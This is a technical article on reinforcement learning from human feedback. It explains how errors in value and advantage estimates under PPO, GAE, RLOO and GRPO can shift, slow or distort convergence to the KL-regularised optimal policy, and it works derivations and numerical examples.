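# Value-function and advantage-estimation error as a source of bias in RLHF-trained policies

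## The policy RLHF aims for and the estimates used to reach it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its responses score well on a measure of human preference. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to give any response a numerical score. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser raises the probability of those that scored higher than usual. A penalty for diverging from the original model keeps the text from degenerating.

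For this combination of score and penalty, an exact formula describes the model that training should produce. That model can't be written down directly, so training moves towards it in small steps. Each step relies on an estimate of how much better than average a response, or a single word in it, was. Errors in these estimates might only slow training down, which a longer run would fix, or they might lead it to the wrong model however long it runs.

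Errors in value and advantage estimates can bias the trained policy even when the reward is perfect. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) distinguishes between two ways fine-tuning can fail, which are choosing a bad target distribution and approximating a good one badly. A faulty reward model leads to the first failure, and faulty estimates during training lead to the second.

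### One reward and many tokens

A language model writes its response y to a prompt x one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, stopping when it produces a special end-of-sequence token. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy π, the prompt plus the tokens so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The reward model scores only finished responses, so it gives a single reward r(x,y) at the end-of-sequence token and no direct reward at earlier tokens.

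The penalty compares π with the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. It equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. This method goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which starts the policy as a copy of the language model and subtracts a penalty whose average is β times the divergence.

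In practice, training applies the penalty token by token. The implementation in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) puts the reward on the last token and subtracts a penalty of β·(log π − log π_ref) at each token. If training has doubled a token's probability, the penalty is β·log 2; if training has made the token less likely, the penalty is negative and increases the return. Because log-probabilities add up along a response, the penalties sum to β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The reward minus this sum is the regularised return of the response. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that RLHF almost always omits the discounting of later rewards common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, since the score applies to the whole response.

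### The tilted optimum

For one prompt, the objective is the average regularised return:

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

where E_π means the average over responses drawn from π. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive its maximum line by line, and the argument is short. Take the factor −β outside and move the reward inside the logarithm:

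J(π) = −β·E_π[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that its sum over all responses need not equal 1. Call that sum the normaliser, and divide by it:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Replacing the denominator with Z(x)·π*(y|x) gives

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* maximises the objective. This tilted optimum is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down by the exponential of its reward.

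Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. On that reading, training aims for a whole distribution over responses, so a policy that gives good responses in the wrong proportions has not reached the goal. Without the penalty (β = 0), any policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses is optimal, which is the collapse the penalty exists to prevent. Lambert reports that many training runs for reasoning tasks now switch the penalty off, and π* does not define the target for those runs.

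The reward r and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* settled on 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 with larger reward models. In *Soft Policy Optimization*, Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train on programming problems with a reward of 0 for a correct solution and −1 for a failed one, and set β to 1/log(100,000), about 0.087. The formula then gives a failed solution one hundred-thousandth of the weight it would have if it were correct.

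The last line of the derivation also measures how far a policy is from the optimum. Rearranged, it reads

β·log Z(x) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*)

A policy's shortfall, the amount by which it misses the best achievable objective, equals β times its KL distance from π*. Cohen and colleagues call this relation remarkable and write that they had not found it in the literature on this kind of reinforcement learning, although the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues includes the same expression up to a factor of −β.

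When β is small, the identity implies that a policy can be far from π* with only a small shortfall in the objective. At β = 0.05, a shortfall of 0.1, which could pass for noise on a training curve, corresponds to a KL distance of 2. The shortfall can be even smaller when a policy drops good responses. Suppose a policy keeps π*'s relative probabilities over responses that make up half of π*'s probability and never produces the rest. Its KL distance from π* is log 2, about 0.69, which lowers the objective by only 0.035 at β = 0.05.

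Something similar seems to have happened when Cohen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm. The model solved more problems on a single attempt than their own method did (8.4 per cent against 6.3), but its success rate over ten attempts fell somewhat during training because the policy quickly learned to produce one solution per problem. The tilted optimum, π*, would have kept the reference model's variety of correct solutions, so the run evidently stopped some way from it, but the result does not show why.

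The derivation assumes that π can assign any distribution over responses to each prompt. A real network shares its weights across prompts, and Korbak and colleagues point out that it may be unable to represent π*. The trained policy can therefore differ from π* even when the estimates are exact.

### Equal returns at the optimum

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x,y) − β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β·log Z(x)

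The left side is the regularised return of response y under π*. The right side does not depend on y, so at the optimum every response to a prompt has the same regularised return. A response with a higher reward has a KL penalty that is larger by the same amount.

The value of a prompt or partial response is the expected regularised return from there onward under the current policy. The advantage of a response or token is how much better it is than the policy's average at that point. At π*, all responses to a prompt have the same regularised return, so every true regularised advantage is zero.

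Conversely, if π gives some probability to every response that π_ref can produce, and every response has the same return c under π, then π equals π*. The equal returns imply that π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp((r(x,y) − c)/β). Since probabilities must sum to 1, c has to equal β·log Z(x), which gives the formula for π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A probability 0.2 and response B probability 0.8. A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and β = 0.5. The weights are 0.2·exp(2) ≈ 1.478 for A and 0.8 for B, which sum to Z ≈ 2.278. The tilted optimum therefore gives A probability 1.478/2.278 ≈ 0.649 and B probability 0.351. The best achievable objective is 0.5·log 2.278 ≈ 0.412. Adding the same constant to both rewards would not change the optimal probabilities.

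| Probability of A | Return of A | Return of B | Objective J | Advantage of A | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (reference) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.200 | +0.800 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.235 | 0.388 | +0.153 | 0.023 |
| 0.649 (optimum) | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.307 | 0.693 | 0.384 | −0.077 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.195 | none | 0.195 | 0 | 0.216 |

When A's probability is below the optimum, A has a positive advantage and training raises its probability. Above the optimum, A's advantage is negative, even though A still has the higher reward. A policy that always gives A scores 0.195, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.200. That policy, in the last row, also shows why the converse needs its condition, since a policy that never produces B has no unequal returns to correct. A language model never reduces B's probability to exactly zero, but it can come close. When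 A's probability is 0.99, B's return is 2.19 and A's is 0.20, so training would raise B's probability sharply whenever B was sampled, but B appears only once in a hundred samples.

The same equality holds token by token. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) gives the value of a partial response s under the optimal policy as β·log Z(s), where Z(s) is the normaliser computed over the completions of s. Cohen and colleagues show that adding a token changes this value by exactly β·log(π*/π_ref) for that token. The token's KL penalty is the same amount, so the two cancel and the token's advantage is zero.

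The exact cancellation requires a KL penalty based on the sampled token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) instead uses the full divergence between the two next-token distributions at each step. The expected total penalty is the same, but at π* the reward minus the penalty is no longer exactly equal across responses. Some papers define the advantage before subtracting any KL penalty, and this advantage is generally not zero at the optimum.

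### How training estimates advantages

The formula for π* does not provide a way to generate text from it. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, but it is also an average under the reference policy, so it can be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues draw 800 responses per prompt, while Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) draw eight in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*. Both groups then train a network to satisfy the equal-returns equation directly. The more common algorithms use the current policy's advantages, which have to be re-estimated throughout training because they change with the policy.

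They use these advantages in the policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which a small change of the network's weights raises the objective fastest:

∇J(π) = E_π[ Σ_t A(s_t, y_t)·∇log π(y_t|s_t) ]

Here s_t is the prompt plus the tokens before position t, y_t is the token at that position, and A is its advantage. The factor ∇log π(y_t|s_t) is the direction that makes the token more likely. The advantage determines whether the weights move along that direction or against it, and how far. The KL penalty also depends on the weights, but the extra gradient term this produces averages to zero.

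With true advantages, the expected update at π* is zero, so a policy that reaches π* stays there on average. We can therefore test any advantage estimator by computing the expected update at π* with its estimates in place of the true advantages. If that update is not zero, training will drift away from the optimum even when it starts there.

A single sampled return is a noisy estimate of how good a token was, so algorithms subtract a baseline from it, usually an approximation of the average return. Any baseline that does not depend on the token being evaluated leaves the average update unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise. The baseline can come from a critic, a learned network that predicts the value at each partial response. The critic error, e, is the prediction minus the true value.

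Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in the 2019 recipe, trains a critic alongside the policy. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and each token receives a KL penalty. The critic, usually another large language model, predicts the value at every position. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then combines the observed returns with the critic's predictions at later positions to estimate an advantage for each token. PPO multiplies this advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive to move the ratio further outside a narrow band around 1. A separate squared-error loss trains the critic to predict the returns. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice, after which the updated policy writes new responses.

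An inaccurate critic can make PPO training fail. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a model to solve competition mathematics with long written reasoning. As is common, they initialized the critic from a reward model, which had learned to score only complete responses and gave low scores to unfinished ones. The resulting advantages were too high, especially for early tokens, and the responses became shorter while accuracy fell. Training the critic beforehand and changing how it learned from returns raised the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 5.6 to 49.0. This gain is large enough to show that critic error matters in practice. But we can't tell from a test score whether the faulty critic changed the policy that training was heading toward or kept training from getting near it.

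Two widely used algorithms use no critic and instead sample a group of G responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other G − 1 responses from each response's reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of all G rewards, including the response's own, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO assigns advantages of 1 to the success and −0.33 to each failure, while GRPO assigns about 1.73 and −0.58. Both algorithms give every token in a response the same advantage, so neither can credit a good step in a failed attempt.

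RLOO and GRPO also put the KL penalty in different places, which changes how the zero-advantage test applies. RLOO subtracts the KL penalty for the whole response from its reward before comparing responses, so it estimates the regularised advantages. GRPO usually compares raw rewards and adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, so the test has to cover the reward and penalty terms together. In the two-response example at the optimum, the average reward is 0.649, so the raw advantage of A is 1 − 0.649 = 0.351. The KL penalty for A is 0.588, which exceeds the average penalty of 0.237 by the same 0.351. The two terms therefore cancel, as long as the gradient of the penalty term is correct and nothing rescales one term without the other.

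## Shifted endpoint and slow approach: how to tell them apart

An endpoint is a policy at which the expected update is zero, so that training would stay there on average. With exact advantages, π* is the only endpoint among policies that give every response some probability. Researchers use the word "bias" for at least four different things that can happen when the advantages are inexact:

- The endpoint shifts. Training settles at some other policy, and further steps do not bring it closer to π*.
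- The approach slows down. Training still heads for π* but needs more steps to get there.
- The effective β changes. Training settles at the policy that would be optimal under a different penalty weight, so the reward tilts π_ref in the right direction but by the wrong amount.
- The endpoint varies between runs. Runs that differ only in their random samples settle at different policies, which can happen even when every estimate is correct on average.

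A longer run cures a slow approach, and retuning β cures a changed effective β. Neither helps when the errors favour the wrong responses.

### Testing an estimator at π*

An estimator passes the zero-advantage test if its errors produce no expected update at π*; otherwise it shifts the endpoint. Let ε(y) be the average error in the estimated advantage of response y. The simplest kind of policy is a table with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response; raising a response's logit raises its probability. For such a tabular policy, the policy gradient changes the logit of y in proportion to

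π*(y)·(ε(y) − ε̄)

where ε̄ is the average of ε over responses drawn from π*. This is zero for every response only if all responses have the same error. An estimator that overrates every response to a prompt by 0.3 therefore passes the test, while one that overrates only the long responses fails it.

Errors at policies other than π* do not affect the endpoint. Suppose an estimator returns half of every true regularised advantage. It is statistically biased at every policy where the advantages are not zero, but at π* the true advantages are zero, so its estimates are too. The estimator therefore leaves the endpoint unchanged and only halves the step size.

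If an estimator halves only the reward's contribution and leaves the KL penalty unchanged, training maximises r/2 minus the usual penalty, which has the same optimum as using r with β doubled. This estimator fails the test at π*, but its expected update is zero at the tilted policy for 2β. In general, the effective β has changed if the expected update is zero at a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(c·r), where c is positive but differs from 1/β, its value at π*.

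Passing the test does not guarantee that a run will reach π*.

### What an unfinished run looks like

A run that stops early also does not reach π*, even if all its estimates are exact. For one idealised algorithm, a formula gives the policy at every step, so we can compare the effects of unfinished training with those of estimation error.

The algorithm is the natural policy gradient. It rescales the ordinary gradient step to follow the steepest direction when distance is measured by change in the policy's probabilities instead of its weights. For a tabular policy, it adds η times the advantage to each response's logit, where η is the step size. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes PPO as one of several mainstream algorithms that generalise this method.

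They write out the update for an entropy penalty, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. With a general π_ref, and treating each whole response as one action, it becomes

log(π_{t+1}/π_ref) = (1 − ηβ)·log(π_t/π_ref) + η·r + constant

The constant is the same for every response and only keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Training starts at π_ref, where the log-ratio is zero. The first step makes the log-ratio η·r plus a constant, and each later step shrinks what is already there by the factor 1 − ηβ and adds another η·r. After t steps,

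log(π_t/π_ref) = c_t·r + constant, with c_t = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t)/β

So the policy is always a tilted version of π_ref. It is the exact optimum for a penalty weight of 1/c_t, which is larger than β and falls towards it as training continues. After t steps, the log-ratio between the policy and π_ref has moved a fraction 1 − (1 − ηβ)^t of the way to its value at the optimum for β. With ηβ = 0.01, that is about 63 per cent after 100 steps.

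The table applies this to the earlier two-response example, in which β is 0.5, with a step size of 0.02.

| Steps | Fraction of the way | Effective β | Probability of A | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | ∞ | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| 50 | 39% | 1.27 | 0.355 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.79 | 0.470 | 0.033 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.58 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| 400 | 98% | 0.51 | 0.641 | 0.0001 |
| no limit | 100% | 0.50 | 0.649 | 0 |

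After 100 steps the shortfall has fallen by 84 per cent, but the probability of A is still well below its optimum. After 200 steps the objective has almost stopped rising, and someone watching only the training curve could easily conclude, wrongly, that the run had finished.

Changing the step size during training changes how fast the policy moves along its path, but not the path itself. *A connection between Tempering and Entropic Mirror Descent* (Chopin, Crucinio and Korba, 2023) studies the same update as a way to sample from a difficult distribution. Each iterate is a geometric mixture, proportional to the starting distribution raised to the power 1 − λ times the target raised to the power λ. Here λ is 1 minus the product of the factors (1 − η_k·β), where η_k is the size of step k. Taking π_ref as the starting distribution and π* as the target gives the tilted family again, with c = λ/β.

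The number of steps needed is roughly proportional to 1/(ηβ), so runs with a small β are the most likely to be unfinished. If β is 0.05 instead of 0.5 and η stays at 0.02, 100 steps cover only 9.5 per cent of the distance to the endpoint. At that point c_t is 1.90, and it would be 2 with no penalty, so the policy has been determined almost entirely by the length of the run rather than by β.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a more general version. If continuous-time natural gradient training on the reward alone, with no penalty, stops at time t, the resulting policy is exactly the optimum for a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Their theorem covers sequences of decisions, such as the tokens of a response, but it assumes a tabular policy and discounted rewards. Stopping early therefore acts like a KL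 penalty even in reasoning runs that omit one.

### Errors that leave the tilted family

Now suppose that the estimated advantage of each response carries the same error ε(y) throughout training. The error enters the update alongside the reward, so the policy settles where

log(π/π_ref) = (r + ε)/β + constant

An error that is the same for every response changes only the normalizing constant. An error proportional to the reward, such as ε = −r/2, changes the effective β. Any other error moves the policy outside the tilted family. No positive β can account for an error that gives a worse response a higher score than a better one, because every tilted policy raises the probability of the higher-reward response more.

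Cen and colleagues illustrate their method with three actions that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Treat these as responses A, B and C, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1. The formulas above then give the following probabilities:

| Situation | A (reward 1.0) | B (reward 0.9) | C (reward 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.0001 |
| Training 63% complete | 0.652 | 0.346 | 0.002 |
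| Reward term halved | 0.618 | 0.375 | 0.007 |
| B overrated by 0.2 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.00003 |

The unfinished run and the run with a halved reward term produce similar policies, and both look like training with too large a β. We can't distinguish them from a single snapshot, but we can by training further, since only the unfinished run will keep moving towards the optimum.

Overrating B reverses the order of the two best responses. Plotting log(π/π_ref) against the reward shows that this policy lies outside the family of tilted policies, for which the points fall on a straight line with slope 1/β. Here the slope is 12.5 from C to B and −10 from B to A. This check needs at least three responses with different rewards, because two points always lie on a line.

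Because the error is divided by β, even a small error can change the policy substantially. An error of 0.2 at β = 0.1 changes the log-odds between two responses by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The update can look harmless near π*, but the penalty that pulls the policy back is equally weak there.

Cen and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee that holds even if the errors change during training. If no estimated value is ever off by more than δ, the policy approaches the optimum at the usual rate until it reaches an error floor proportional to δ. This floor is an upper limit on the damage, so the theorem does not show that a given critic shifts the endpoint. For example, if every estimate is too high by exactly δ, the theorem gives the same floor even though the endpoint does not move.

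### From a table to a neural network

Separating unfinished training cleanly from error depends on using the tabular natural gradient. With an ordinary gradient, even a tabular policy can leave the tilted family as it approaches π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, a common correct solution with probability 0.3 and a rare correct solution with probability 0.1. Correct solutions get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. At the start, both correct solutions have an advantage of 0.6, and a natural gradient step raises their logits equally. An ordinary gradient step multiplies each advantage by the response's probability, so it raises the common solution's logit by 0.18η and the rare one's by only 0.06η. The ratio of their probabilities then rises above 3 to 1, its value at π*.

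π* is still the endpoint, and the penalty eventually restores the ratio. But if the run stops before then, it has lost some of its variety without a single error in its advantages. This could be part of the reason why the PPO run by Cohen and colleagues settled on one solution per problem, though they did not test for it.

Cen and colleagues plotted the paths of both methods for their three-action example, and the natural gradient took the more direct route to the optimum. It can also be much faster. They cite a constructed problem on which the ordinary policy gradient needs a number of steps at least exponential in the size of the problem. No practical run could distinguish an approach that slow from a shifted endpoint.

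A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including responses to different prompts. Errors on separate prompts can cancel or add up. The step size η in the formula has no simple counterpart among the settings of a real optimiser.

There is some evidence that real training resembles the formula. Early in a run, or without a penalty, c_t grows in proportion to the number of steps, so log-probabilities should change along fairly straight lines. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) examines models trained on tasks where a program can check the answers, tracking the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of reasoning traces written by the base model. A straight line through the training steps typically accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in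 a token's log-probability. The probabilities of "wait" and "but" rose steadily, while those of "earlier" and "alternatively" fell. This fits the formula but is a weak test of it, because the tilted family also requires the slopes to follow the rewards, and an error that stays the same throughout training would produce straight lines too.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, using runs that periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each stage reaches its optimum, k stages multiply π_ref by exp(r/β) k times, so the result should be the same policy as a single run with penalty weight β/k. In the experiments, the two procedures matched on the reward model's score, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets, so the networks evidently learned different policies.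 Two language models can therefore behave differently even when their effective β on the training reward matches.

### Noise that averages to zero

The errors discussed so far are averages over repeated sampling. Actual estimates also contain noise, because each update uses only a few sampled responses. Noise with mean zero does not change the expected update at any policy, and its lasting effect depends on the step size.

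The policy can settle at the endpoint if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, because the noise then averages out, but it never settles if the steps stay constant. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, analyse a constant step γ with independent, zero-mean noise on a smooth function that curves upwards everywhere. The effect of the starting point soon fades, and the process then fluctuates indefinitely, typically by an amount proportional to the square root of γ. The average position differs from the true minimum by an amount proportional to γ, unless the function is quadratic, in which case the two are equal.

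The two-response example shows both effects when the policy is trained by natural gradient with η = 0.02 and β = 0.5, and the estimated difference between the returns of A and B has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log-odds of A then behave as they would for a quadratic function, averaging exactly the optimal 0.614 with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The probability of A typically strays by about 0.03 from its optimal 0.649, and its average is about 0.0007 too low because probability is a curved function of the log-odds. Raising η to 0.08 doubles the typical fluctuation and quadruples the offset in the average.

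For a single saved model, the fluctuation matters far more than the offset. Two saved models can differ noticeably even when their runs have the same long-run average, so a difference between them does not show that the runs have different endpoints. Reducing the step size helps to identify the cause, because the effects of constant-step noise shrink with the step size while a shifted endpoint stays where it is. Dieuleveut and colleagues cancel most of the offset by doubling the average from a run with step size γ and subtracting the average from a run with step size 2γ.

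The RLHF objective does not meet the conditions of their theorem. Cen and colleagues note that even the single-state version lacks the required curvature, so the result is at best a guide to what happens near π*. The noise also depends on the algorithm. With RLOO, all returns are equal at π*, so every estimated advantage is exactly zero whichever responses the policy samples, and the sampling noise vanishes along with the average update. A critic with an error at π* leaves some noise there.

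### A different "algorithmic bias"

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use "bias" for a property of π* itself. They want the model to give competing answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. π* generally doesn't, because it multiplies those preferences by the probabilities of the reference policy. Suppose that people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, the reward matches this preference exactly, β is 1, and π_ref already favours apples by 80 to 20. The odds multiply, and π* recommends apples about 90 per cent of the time. If π_ref almost never mentions oranges, π* will almost never mention them either, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

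Perfect advantage estimates would reproduce this bias exactly. Xiao and colleagues write that early stopping can reduce the bias but cannot remove it, since the target is wrong for their purpose. In the fruit example, the share of apples starts at 80 per cent and only rises during training, so stopping early cannot bring it below 80 per cent. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained using PPO with the standard KL penalty had a divergence of 2.23 from the reward model's preferences, and their modified penalty reduced it to 1.57. Both figures measure distance from those preferences rather than from π*, so neither measures how much error the critic introduced.

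Müller and Cayci use "algorithmic bias" in another sense, to mean an algorithm's tendency to select one policy when several are equally good. Without a penalty, the natural gradient converges to the optimal policy closest to its starting point in a KL-based distance. With a positive β there is only one optimum, so this bias does not arise.

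## Why an inaccurate baseline alone does not move the endpoint

An algorithm can subtract a critic's prediction from the observed return as a baseline, or it can replace part of that return with the prediction. If the prediction is used only as a baseline, its errors add noise but don't change the average update, however large they are. This result is the strongest support for the view that value errors only slow training down. The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the token being evaluated and that the responses come from the current policy.

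### The proof

Let b(s_t) be any number computed from the prompt and the tokens before position t. Subtracting it from the return changes the expected update at that position by −b(s_t) times the average of ∇log π(y_t|s_t) over the policy's own choice of token. That average is zero:

Σ π(y_t|s_t)·∇log π(y_t|s_t) = Σ ∇π(y_t|s_t) = ∇ Σ π(y_t|s_t) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over the vocabulary, and the first step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π. The result is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so any increase in one token's probability is offset by decreases in the others. This holds even if b is far from the true value. It could be zero, a random number or the output of an untrained critic.

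With λ = 1, GAE estimates a token's advantage as the observed regularised return from that token onward, minus the critic's prediction at s_t. An error of e(s_t) in that prediction adds −e(s_t)·∇log π(y_t|s_t) to the sampled update, but this term averages to zero. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) states that, for reinforcement learning in general, the full-return estimator gives an unbiased gradient for any value estimate, while estimators that stop early and substitute the critic's prediction are biased unless that prediction is exact.

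The cancellation holds at every policy, not only at π*, so a bad critic with λ = 1 doesn't shift the endpoint or change the effective β. The critic must make its predictions before it trains on the batch, since otherwise its output at s_t would partly reflect the return that followed. The result also holds only on average. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the choice among neutral baselines can still change where an individual run ends up.

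### What an accurate baseline buys

The table shows the effect of the baseline in the earlier two-response example, where A has reward 1, B has reward 0 and β is 0.5. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of A, and each row gives the update from a single sampled response before multiplying by the step size.

| Policy | Baseline | Update if A is sampled | Update if B is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
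|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 (exact value) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Reference | 0 (none) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Reference | 5.2 (too high by 5) | −3.36 | 1.04 | 0.16 | 1.76 |
| Optimum | 0.412 (exact value) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimum | 5.412 (too high by 5) | −1.76 | 3.24 | 0 | 2.39 |

When the baseline is too high by 5, sampling the better response at the reference policy makes that response less likely. Sampling B makes the better response more likely and happens four times as often, so the average update is still 0.16. The individual updates are noisier, and averaging out the noise takes about 54 times as many samples as it would with the exact value as the baseline.

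All returns are equal at π*, so using the exact value as the baseline removes the noise completely there. Any other baseline leaves noise with a standard deviation proportional to its error, so a run with a constant step size keeps fluctuating around π*.

Away from π*, another baseline can give less noise than the exact value. At the reference policy, for example, a baseline of 0.8 would give an update of 0.16 for either response, with no noise. But in practice critics are usually too inaccurate for this difference to matter much. Tucker and colleagues measured the sources of gradient noise on simulated robot-control tasks and found that learned baselines left much more noise than exact ones. They concluded that better value estimates should be a priority.

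Noise can also stop averaging to zero if the optimiser treats large updates differently from small ones. Many training setups cap the size of the gradient. If the cap were 1 in the last row of the table, the updates would become −1 and +1, with an average of −0.30, and training would drift away from π*. A large batch mostly prevents this, because the cap applies to the average over many responses, and the noise in that average is smaller and more symmetrical.

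### Leave-one-out baselines

RLOO obtains a neutral baseline without a critic, by using the average return of the other responses in the group:

Â_i = R_i − (1/(G−1))·Σ_{j≠i} R_j

where R_i is the regularised return of response i. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, credit the estimator to Kool and colleagues (2019) and apply it to RLHF.

The baseline for response i is random, but it depends only on the other responses, which the policy generates independently. If we hold those fixed, the baseline is a constant, and the proof above applies. Its expected contribution is therefore zero for each set of other responses, so averaging over all possible sets adds no bias.

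For a group of G responses, the baseline equals the value of the prompt on average, and its variance is that of a single return divided by G − 1. In a group of two, the baseline is the other response's return, which can be a poor estimate of the value, but the gradient remains unbiased.

The whole estimate can also be written as a comparison of pairs. With g_i standing for ∇log π(y_i|x), the average of Â_i·g_i over the group equals

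(1/(G(G−1)))·Σ_{i<j} (R_i − R_j)·(g_i − g_j)

Each pair moves probability from the response with the lower return to the one with the higher return, in proportion to the difference. A constant added to all returns cancels within every pair. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses group baselines using the statistical theory of such pairwise averages, known as U-statistics, and proves that the group method is asymptotically equivalent to an oracle algorithm that knows the true value function. This is because the extra noise from estimating the average shrinks faster, as the sample grows, than the noise from sampling the responses.

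### The argument for accepting the noise

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that RLHF has little need for PPO's methods of reducing noise. Researchers developed those methods for agents that start from random or weak policies, where noisy updates can be destructive. A pretrained and fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so Ahmadian and colleagues expected its gradients to vary much less and saw no reason to accept bias to reduce noise further.

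They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue data. The reward fell steadily as λ decreased from 1. Since the λ = 1 run also used a learned critic, the comparison comes close to directly testing the critic's two roles, as a baseline and as a replacement for observed returns. The critic's predictions did less harm as a baseline.

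The main experiments added a summarisation dataset, TL;DR, and a second model, Pythia-6.9B. GPT-4 stood in for human judges and compared each model's responses with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
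| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1 and a critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The moving-average baseline is the average of all rewards seen during training, so it ignores the prompt. It did at least as well as a learned critic in all three settings, which suggests that an inaccurate baseline did little harm here. The λ = 1 method beat PPO by 2.8 to 20.3 percentage points. PPO also clips large policy changes, but removing the clipping made no meaningful difference in a separate test, so the gap more likely comes from using the critic's estimates in place of returns.

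The experiments don't establish that PPO had a different endpoint. Each score comes from the checkpoint with the highest test reward in a run of limited length, and no score measures the distance from π*. Slower convergence to the same endpoint could produce the same ranking.

Yuan and colleagues later got a large gain from repairing PPO's critic, which suggests that PPO did poorly here partly because its critic was poor. Their faulty critic had also shortened responses, and something similar may have happened in the Llama dialogue runs, where responses averaged 16.5 tokens for PPO and 60.6 for RLOO.

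The low-noise premise is also less secure for long reasoning. Noise from baseline errors at different positions is uncorrelated, so its variance adds up over the response. Errors that are harmless over 60 tokens can matter over several thousand. Ahmadian and colleagues also trained on fresh responses. Clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, which suggests that the policy had barely changed since generating them. Many newer systems train on responses from older versions of the policy.

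### Baselines that depend on the sampled token

The proof takes b(s_t) outside the average over tokens. If the baseline is instead a function φ(s_t, y_t) of the sampled token, it has to stay inside, and its contribution no longer vanishes:

Σ π(y_t|s_t)·φ(s_t, y_t)·∇log π(y_t|s_t) = ∇E_π[φ(s_t, y_t)]

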